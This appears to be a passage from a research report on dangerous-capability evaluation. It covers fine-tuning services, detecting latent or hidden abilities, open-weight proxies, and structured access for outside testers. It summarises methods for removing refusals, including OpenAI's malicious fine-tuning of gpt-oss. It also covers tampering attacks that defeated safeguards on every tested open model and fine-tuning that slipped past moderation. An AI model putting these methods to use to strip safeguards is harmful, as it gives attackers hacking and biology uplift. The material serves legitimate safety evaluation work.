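A grader also restores a little of the freedom that customers lose because the loss is fixed, since they can reward anything that software can score. Like open contests, graders suit hacking much better than biology, because software can check a captured flag but not a laboratory protocol.

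Fine-tuning through these services can be expensive. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job once training and grading have cost $5,000, but the customer can then resume it with no further limit. For Gemini 3 and later, Google charges 1.5 times as much for a call to a tuned model as for a call to the base model.

### What is on sale in late 2026

| Developer | Newest closed model that customers can tune | Method | Developer's best public model |
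|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | Supervised | Gemini 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Reinforcement | Gemini 4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (April 2025), existing customers only | Supervised | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, through Microsoft | GPT-5 (August 2025), private preview | Reinforcement | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Supervised | Claude Fable 5.2 |

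OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service in stages, and outsiders who aren't already active customers can no longer use it to test a model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting jobs on May 7, 2026 from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* covers only the GPT-4.1 family. Reinforcement fine-tuning covered only o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026, so it seems no models are left to train that way.

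A few outsiders may be able to fine-tune GPT-5 through Microsoft. In May 2026, Microsoft listed reinforcement fine-tuning of the model as a private preview that some subscribers would not get. GPT-5 was then nine months old, and OpenAI will remove that version from its own API on December 11.

Anthropic's fine-tuning offer is the furthest behind. In 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* presented Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service, as the only fully managed way to fine-tune a Claude model. The model offered, Claude 3 Haiku, was Anthropic's most compact even then. Two years later, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed it as the only Claude model, although AWS's *Models at a glance* shows that Bedrock customers can send prompts to Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

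Google offers tuning for a model much closer to its own frontier. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, eleven weeks after the model did. Google had released the first of its Gemini 4 models on October 13, but its notes from August to late November announce no tuning for any of them. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so a tester can tune a recent model, but not the one most likely to be dangerous.

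Some of these platforms also tune open-weight models. Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen models in February 2026, according to an AWS announcement. This saves testers from renting and running the hardware, but anyone can already download and train these models.

Tuning an older model is still useful despite the lag. If GPT-4.1 can be trained to do something dangerous, Astra can presumably do it too. But if the older model fails, testers learn very little about the newer one, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range showed.

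### Removing refusals and bringing out skill

In a capability test, fine-tuning can stop the model refusing, and it can improve the model's performance on the task, either by bringing out an existing ability or by teaching a new one. Redwood Research describes two common elicitation methods that roughly match these uses. Testers can prompt a helpful-only model, which is convenient because the same model works for many tests, or they can fine-tune the model on the particular dangerous task, which they have to do again for each task.

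An outsider mostly can't train away a model's refusals on hazardous subjects through a commercial service. The direct method is to show the model examples of hazardous requests being answered, which the screening is meant to catch. Usage policies that prohibit asking for help with weapons presumably cover training files too. Fine-tuning may still weaken refusals by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a test suite for how well models' safeguards survive modification, cite several findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can destabilise safeguards. But a tester can't count on this, and any filters outside the model would presumably keep running.

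The second job is more feasible, as long as the training tasks are harmless. Nothing obvious would stop a customer from training Gemini 3.8 Flash on old capture-the-flag puzzles or undergraduate biology. It is uncertain whether training on harmless tasks brings out related dangerous skills. It did in Che and colleagues' experiments on unlearning, where one training step on harmless biology brought back much of the hazardous knowledge.

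Training a model on one skill can also fail to improve a closely related one. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a small chess model on games in which nobody was ever in check, then trained it on 3,072 examples of replies to checks by a knight. A player can't block a knight's check by putting a piece in the way. The share of probability that the model put on legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90 on new knight checks, but fell from 0.39 to 0.35 on positions where blocking was the only legal reply. The model had fewer than 10 million weights, so a frontier model may well transfer better. Still, a tester who trains a model on harmless puzzles and sees no improvement on the sensitive task could be seeing the same failure to transfer.

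Even after fine-tuning, a model may refuse the tester's hazardous questions. Google offers tuning and fewer refusals on separate models. Anyone with an account can fine-tune Gemini 3.8 Flash on permitted data. Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, a more permissive version for defensive security work, is open only to customers approved through Google's Fairwind Program, and there is no mention of tuning for it in Google's notes. A tester needs both on the same model to find out what it could do with further training and no refusals.

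### How little training an ability needs

Several recent measurements suggest that bringing out an existing ability takes very little training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many of a model's weights can change during fine-tuning and measures how much of the usual improvement remains. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gap between a model with no fine-tuning and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The LoRA adapter in the earlier example has 131,072 adjustable numbers for a single matrix, so the small adapters that commercial services use probably do not limit testers. However, the study measures the number of weights trained, while a tester's costs depend on examples and computing time.

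*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information in a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability. Teaching a new ability to the same level takes orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

The measure behind this result comes from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They point out that an ability the model has but doesn't show can look identical, before training, to one that it lacks. The difference appears in how fast the model improves. Excess description length (EDL) adds up the model's loss on each of n training examples just before it learns from that example, and subtracts the loss that the finished model would have on n new ones:

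EDL = Σ_i loss_i − n × loss_final

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both reach a loss of 0.1 bits after 100 examples. The first gets there after one example, so its total loss is 2 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.9 bits. Subtracting 10 bits, the loss on 100 examples at the final rate, gives an EDL of 1.9 bits. The second improves steadily, so its average loss is about 1.05 bits, its total is 105 and its EDL is 95. Both models start and finish with the same scores, but the second had to absorb 50 times as much information, which suggests that the first probably had the knowledge already.

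An API customer may be able to do this calculation, at least roughly. Microsoft's service reports the loss on each training batch and the validation loss at the end of every pass, which are the two quantities in the formula. The result would need careful interpretation, because Donoway and colleagues warn that models often learn the answer format early, and a model that has only learned to reply with a single letter will also show a sudden gain.

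A sturdier check is to compare the model with others. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a suspect model while letting only a random fraction p of its weights change, and divides its score by the score with all the weights free:

R = score with fraction p trained / score with every weight trained

It does the same to similar models that are believed not to have the behaviour. If the suspected model shows most of the behaviour after training only a tiny fraction of its parameters, and the others don't, the behaviour was probably there from the start. Customers can't run this test on a commercial service, where the closest setting they can change is the size of the adapter.

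Marosi and Antal's main experiments cover a harder case, in which developers deliberately leave a subject out of the training data. They trained chess models without scoring them on their replies to check, then restored that part of the training. The models reached the target level with less than 1% of the data that a new model needs, or between 3% and 7.5% if the count includes some general training to restart the process. To test whether the models were just fast learners, they also taught them an equally difficult rule made by scrambling the moves. This took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the real replies, so the rest of the chess training had evidently taught most of the skill.

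The researchers found that a model that missed some training needs less data to reach a given level of skill as it gets better in general. Suppose the target is to put 60% of the probability on legal replies, and a normally trained model at the same stage of progress puts 80% on them. In chess and in ordinary web text, the model that missed the training then needs about a tenth of the data it would need if the normal model were at 60%. If the normal model is at 92%, the other model needs about a hundredth. The largest model in the study, with 7 billion weights, followed much the same pattern when it regained a programming language that the researchers had filtered out of its training text.

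These percentages can still amount to a lot of text. Marosi and Antal cite an earlier study in which models regained knowledge of a medical subject that had been filtered from their training data, after retraining on less than 0.2% as much text as their original training used. If a frontier model was trained on ten trillion tokens, 0.2% would be 20 billion, or roughly 150 times what fits in one of Microsoft's 512 MB files at four bytes a token. The share needed shrinks as models grow, so the real figure may be far lower. Still, a commercial service is better suited to bringing out knowledge a model partly has than to restoring a subject missing from its training data.

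Fine-tuning a model to show an ability it already has costs little in computing but can cost a lot in expert time. If a tester needs 300 demonstrations of 2,000 tokens each and trains on them three times, the total is 1.8 million tokens, which would cost $90 if training were priced like Fable 5.1's output. Ruling out a one-in-10,000 success rate on a single task by sampling would cost $15,000 at the same price per token. But if each demonstration takes an expert an hour to write, the tester also needs 300 hours from someone who can already do the task. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one good demonstration for tasks with long answers, which would remove almost all of that cost. Microsoft tells its customers that ten examples won't noticeably change a model and recommends hundreds or thousands, but a business usually wants to teach a model something about its own work, which takes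 more data than unlocking what the model already knows.

### One service for testers and everyone else

Evaluators ask for fine-tuning without the usual screening largely because screening removes the examples that matter most and may strengthen the refusals that the tester is trying to get past. If a few hundred examples can bring out a dangerous ability, a test without fine-tuning will underestimate what someone who stole the weights could get from the model. A low score after screened training could mean that the model lacks the ability, that training on harmless examples didn't carry over to dangerous tasks, or that the model is still refusing. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders need to know whether a company ran its own tests on fine-tuned versions to interpret the published scores properly.

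Providers have the same difficulty screening fine-tuning data that they already have with prompts. An honest tester and an attacker would upload the same file, so a screen based only on the data must accept or reject both. Google once erred toward openness when it let customers tune Gemini 1.5 on unrestricted data. Stricter screening is not a complete solution either. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning made models behave harmfully without triggering the moderation used on commercial services.

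A company that keeps a model's weights has protections that the publisher of an open model lacks. It can mix safety examples into every customer's training, repair the fine-tuned model afterwards, monitor how the customer uses it and delete it. Hossain and colleagues note that the first two work only where one party controls the fine-tuning. Those two also restore the refusals the tester wanted to remove, and may make the model's skill harder to measure.

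That leaves checking the customer's identity, which is how Google decides who gets its permissive cyber models. For fine-tuning, this would require a separate service with the screening turned off and a short list of approved users. None of the companies here sells such a service for its strongest models.

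## Can an open-weight model stand in for a closed one?

A tester who can't fine-tune GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can instead fine-tune a proxy model, an open-weight model that somewhat resembles them. Anyone with enough hardware can download a strong open-weight model, train away its refusals, fine-tune it on any data and read its activations. The tester measures how much the proxy's score improves, then assumes that the closed model would improve similarly.

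A tester can measure what training does to the open model without anyone's permission, but applying the result to the closed model is a prediction the tester cannot check.

### How dangerous could someone make gpt-oss?

OpenAI ran an unusually thorough experiment of this kind on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain. OpenAI trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a process it called malicious fine-tuning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

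OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning tools, access to specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on it. OpenAI played the attacker using the same training software it uses for its own reasoning models, which means few real attackers would have had better tools.

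The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it reasoned, because the company's earlier work had shown that browsing raises scores on biological risk tests. The training data included public question sets, OpenAI's own biology data and the browsing tasks used for its Deep Research product. In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team used o3 to insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

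Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. The clearest case was a test of long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model passed the expert level of about 20%. On tests of debugging protocols, the trained model still fell short of the experts, even with the extra data. The threshold on one of these tests was 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

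The researchers compared the results with a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biology. A model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

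The researchers had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer, but this majority voting didn't improve its scores. Voting cancels out random errors, so the model presumably made the remaining errors consistently.

The hacking results were weaker. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a browser, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They blocked websites that contained solutions. The score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. This comparison used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

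Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After training, it didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too soon, and it had already been trained extensively in that kind of work.

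The team also tried supervised training on successful attempts by a stronger model, and a scaffold that proposed several next steps and picked the best. Neither added more than four percentage points. To estimate what repeated attempts would achieve, they fitted this curve to the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in k tries:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single try, and α allows for tries that fail in the same way. If α is 1, the tries are independent, and a smaller α means each extra try helps less. The fit suggested gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own machines, but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

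The researchers did not give the rival open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, the same training or tools as gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. The omission was tolerable for OpenAI's purpose, which was to learn whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to the danger from models already available. Training the rivals could only have made gpt-oss look less exceptional. But a tester who wants to use gpt-oss as a proxy needs to know how much the same training would add to a different model, which the study doesn't measure.

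The study may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small, that their scaffolds were simple, and that they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

### Carrying the gain over

Suppose an open model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks when prompted and 55% after fine-tuning. A closed model solves 70% when prompted, and the tester wants to know what it would score after the same fine-tuning.

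One answer is that training adds the same number of points:

70 + (55 − 40) = 85

Another is that training closes the same share of the remaining gap. The open model had 60 points left to gain and gained 15, which is a quarter. The closed model has 30 left:

70 + (15 / 60) × 30 = 77.5

A third answer uses odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares models on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Training raised the open model's odds from 40/60 to 55/45, a factor of about 1.83, or 105 points on that scale. Raising the closed model's odds by the same factor would take its success rate to 81%.

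The closed model might also stay at 70%, if its developer has already given it equivalent training. A company that has promised stronger safeguards at 80% would have to add them under two of these four answers. The data from the open model fit all four equally well, and nobody has checked which is right for the strongest closed models.

Results from different open models don't support a fixed rule. In experiments by Niyigaba and colleagues, the same worked examples helped one model greatly and made another worse. Hossain and colleagues found that training a raw text predictor to be an assistant may affect how well it resists tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3.

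How much extra training improves hacking ability also varies a great deal. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and attributes all the improvement to further reinforcement learning and artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. A tester who used gpt-oss as the proxy would have concluded that more training adds almost nothing to hacking ability, while one who used GLM-5.2 would have concluded that more training can double it. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Z.ai had a developer's resources and probably trained for much longer than an outside tester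 could.

A tester should also ask where the 15 points came from. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Suppose removing refusals raised the open model's score from 40% to 50%, and training in hacking raised it to 55%. If the closed model's 70% came from a helpful-only version, which has no refusals left to remove, only the last 5 points are relevant. The first method then predicts 75% and the second 73%, well below the earlier figures.

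In biology, even the closed model's starting score may be uncertain because the model refuses some questions. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on a test about dangerous human pathogens, and that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. SecureBio corrects for this by scoring only the answered questions, but a model may refuse the harder or more dangerous ones more often. If a tester adds a proxy's gain to this score, both numbers in the estimate are uncertain.

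### How far behind are open models?

A proxy nearly as capable as the closed model should give a better prediction, but that alone doesn't determine which rule to use. Researchers usually measure the difference in capability as a lag, the number of months since closed models first reached the level of today's best open model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models lagged closed ones in overall capability by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It equates the four-month lag to 8 points on its combined index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3's hacking ability at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

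Government testers get similar results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short hacking tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

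| Estimate | Published | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for public tests, or its training data may contain the answers. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On a public software benchmark, the model scored 75%, against 87% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a private one that CAISI built, it scored 42%, against 61%. A tester who picks a proxy because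 its public scores match the closed model's may therefore end up with a weaker model than intended.

None of these estimates covers biology on its own, and AISI warns against applying its hacking result to other subjects. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered them more often and in more detail than the American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

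The gpt-oss study gives a rough estimate of how far open models trailed closed ones in 2025. After its extra training, the model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, about four months after OpenAI released o3. That is one comparison on a handful of tests, and closed models have improved a lot since. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52% on SecureBio's virology test, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested, open or closed, and any human expert who had taken the test. Open models were clearly behind on that test, but the result doesn't show by how many months.

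These comparisons also mostly measure open models without special effort to draw out their abilities. AISI says its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly. CAISI ran the closed models with their filters off, but it left every model's refusal training in place and tested no open model whose refusals someone had removed. The true lag is shorter than the table suggests if fine-tuning adds more to open models than to closed ones, and longer if it adds more to closed models.

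### Different data and missing abilities

Two models with the same score can have learned from very different data. If one was trained on thousands of hacking exercises and the other picked up its skill from ordinary programming, the first would probably gain less from more of those exercises. Outsiders rarely know enough about a closed model's training to judge how much it would gain. A developer may also have trained its open model partly on a closed model's outputs, which can make the two look more alike than they are.

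Filtered data is a particular problem in biology. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Fine-tuning can bring out only what a model has learned. If a developer removed a subject from the proxy's training data, a small gain from fine-tuning may be due to the filter, and the closed model may have learned the subject in full. If the closed model's data was filtered more strictly than the proxy's, the proxy may instead overstate what the closed model can do.

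Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the effect of their filter by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way. The two did about equally well on general tests. They trained o4-mini not to refuse requests, as they had gpt-oss, and expected it to do better on biology, but the two models' scores were similar, so the filter had apparently made little difference.

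This comparison is unusually useful because the researchers had the weights of both models and trained both not to refuse. An outsider would need this kind of experiment to check whether an open-weight model is a good proxy for a closed one. But o4-mini never received the extra biology training, so the experiment didn't test whether that training would have helped both models equally. Both models also came from one company and presumably shared much of their training, whereas GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5.2 have much less in common.

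The result also applies only to a fairly mild filter. When half the documents on a subject are removed, many of the remaining ones probably repeat the same facts. Removing a subject completely could have a much larger effect. Wallace and colleagues suggest that training gpt-oss on the documents they had filtered out might produce further gains.

A proxy is least useful for an ability that only the strongest models have. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest closed models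 achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Kimi K3 had no successes in 41 tasks, so its true success rate on tasks like these could still be as high as about 7%, but that is far below the closed models' 49%. If a tester rewarded Kimi K3 for arbitrary code execution, training would probably stall for lack of successes, as it did with the locked maths models, while a closed model that already succeeds half the time could improve quickly. Partial credit for intermediate steps would help Kimi K3, but its improvement would still be a poor guide to how much the closed model would improve.

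The proxy may also fail because of how it is set up. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran a slightly compressed version on its own servers, because Z.ai appeared to use the same compression for its customers. To check the set-up, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also found that scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. An independent tester who skips these checks may mistake a badly configured proxy for a weak one, or count the effect of a better prompt as a gain from training.

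Over time, open models acquire abilities that only closed models had. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete software exploits without human help, five months after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could do so. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's tests support this finding. In those tests, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. An open-weight proxy can therefore show what last spring's closed models might do with more training, but by then their developers have usually released newer ones.

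### What open models are good for

Open models are good for developing test methods. Most of the experiments on hidden abilities described earlier used them, because researchers need the weights to lock an ability, remove it or examine the model's internals. A method that fails on open models with known hidden abilities probably doesn't deserve much trust on a closed one.

Hossain and colleagues compared nine ways of tampering with safeguards on 21 open models. At least one method worked on every model, including five that researchers had specially hardened. After the worst attack, each model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly it answers harmful requests. The team counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, some models seemed highly dangerous because they complied with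 every request, even though the tampering had damaged them too badly to be much use. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for a dangerous-capability test should make the same check.

The provider of an open model also can't change or withdraw it, AISI points out, so another team can repeat a test years later on exactly the same weights. On a commercial service, the same model name can later point to a different version, and the provider can shut the model down.

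Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A tester could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. That is useful for working out how many attempts a test needs or whether a new scaffold helps, although DeepSeek V4-Pro is worse at hacking.

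Testing an open model also shows directly what attackers can already do. If a tester fine-tunes GLM-5.3 and finds that it can do something dangerous, anyone else with the weights can do the same. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks in October 2026, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. It is a lower bound on what attackers can now do, because fine-tuning might improve it.

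Developers can use such results to judge how much a new model would add to the existing danger, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could take open models past a dangerous threshold. Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, scored 32% on the 41 V8 flaws, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2. Each new model also raises the baseline for judging the next one.

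## What deeper access have outside testers been given?

Commercial fine-tuning covers only older or smaller closed models, and results from an open-weight proxy may not carry over to a closed one. A developer could avoid both problems through structured access, which lets selected outsiders study its strongest models deeply without being able to copy them. Developers have given a few evaluators some of this access, mostly by switching off safeguards or showing them the raw chain of thought. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and agreed to let four organisations examine its internal models, mainly to find out whether the models misbehave rather than how much harm they could help someone do.

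### Four ways to give access

A developer can build a research API that lets testers record a model's activations during an answer, or train the model on their own data with their own loss function. The developer's servers run the operations and return the results. Commercial fine-tuning is a narrow version of this. A full version would also let testers train away refusals or steer the activations. Many testers could use it at once, from anywhere, but they could use only the operations the developer had built, so an unusual experiment might have to wait for an engineer to add support for it.

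Testers can also work at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues, in their January 2026 paper on access, list precautions that other industries use for such visits, including document rooms and escorts. On the developer's own machines, testers could in principle use any method the staff use, and could ask the people who trained the model why a run failed. In practice, testers can do only what the developer permits. On-site work takes a lot of staff time on both sides, and few people can take part.

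A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs programs on data even the computer's owner can't read. The evaluator and the developer first agree on a test program. The hardware then produces a signed statement of which program is running. Once both sides have checked it, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. Only the agreed result, such as a score, comes out. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them.

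Enclaves work well for a fixed set of questions or a fine-tuning run that both sides have fully planned. They are much worse for most elicitation, in which a tester reads a failed attempt, guesses what went wrong and changes the scaffold. If the enclave returns only a score, the tester can't see why the model failed. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove it had run a particular computation without revealing the private data behind it. These proofs could make published scores more trustworthy but wouldn't help testers elicit better performance from the model.

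The most generous option, which goes beyond structured access, is to give a vetted group, such as a government laboratory, a copy of the weights. The group can use every method, and the developer can't limit what the group runs or withdraw the model halfway through. This option also carries the greatest risk of a leak.

| Design | Elicitation methods it allows | What limits the tester |
|---|---|---|
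| Research API | Prompting, log-probabilities, fine-tuning on any data, custom loss functions, changes to activations | The operations the developer has built |
| Work on site | In principle, anything the developer's staff can do | Permissions, time and the number of people |
| Secure enclave | Fixed tests and training runs agreed in advance | Little chance to read failures and adjust |
| Copy of the weights | Everything | The tester's own hardware and skill |

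### Three access levels and the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that includes. It allows for three standards: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

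| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Helpful-only version, checkpoints (versions saved during training), raw chain of thought, filters off | Unscreened fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control of sampling, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, custom loss functions, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Full internal reports and transcripts, breakdown of the training data |
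| Time | At least 20 business days | No extra time | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step-changes, or releases that depend on the results |

The levels depend partly on an interpretation of the Code, which requires companies to give outside evaluators the model version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues reason that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the cost and the security risk are about equal. A company could reply that the Code requires this only after release. The researchers accept that people may read the Code differently, and they caution that following best practice doesn't necessarily mean complying with the Code.

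The Code is more specific about time, giving 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If it takes two days to run a set of tasks, read the failures and fix the scaffold, a tester can do that twice in five business days and ten times in 20. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, and they found no company that had given more than 20 business days. During longer access, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

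Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test because they reduce the number of samples needed. Other kinds of access are harder to substitute for one another. For example, even an evaluator with the full training data would struggle to find a backdoor by prompting alone.

### What evaluators have received

OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, they tested offensive hacking and whether the model could plan workable laboratory experiments, among other things. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a collection of companies' answers to questions from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, OpenAI lists its testers for o3 as the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, the security firm now called Irregular. OpenAI gave outside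 assessors early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates.

Some evaluators have also tested models without the usual safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by METR and SecureBio on helpful-only versions or versions without guardrails. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off.

METR has seen the raw chain of thought of unreleased models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public details METR could disclose in the public version.

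The government institutes have had unusually close access to the safeguards. The January paper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details such as known weaknesses and the scores the classifiers produced. This helps an institute judge how easily an attacker could get past the classifiers, but it gives little information about what the model could do after that.

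Evidence that outside testers were given fine-tuning or log-probabilities is much harder to find. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's fine-tuning API before its release, but that was a check on a commercial product. Charnock and colleagues call AL2 the state of the art, citing fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities that companies had offered by 2023, but they name no evaluator who had all three on one model. Some of these were probably features of the ordinary API, and OpenAI no longer offers log-probabilities or a custom temperature on Astra. An academic with an ordinary account could therefore do some things with a 2023 model that even a contracted evaluator may be unable to do with a 2026 one. In January 2026, the researchers found that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

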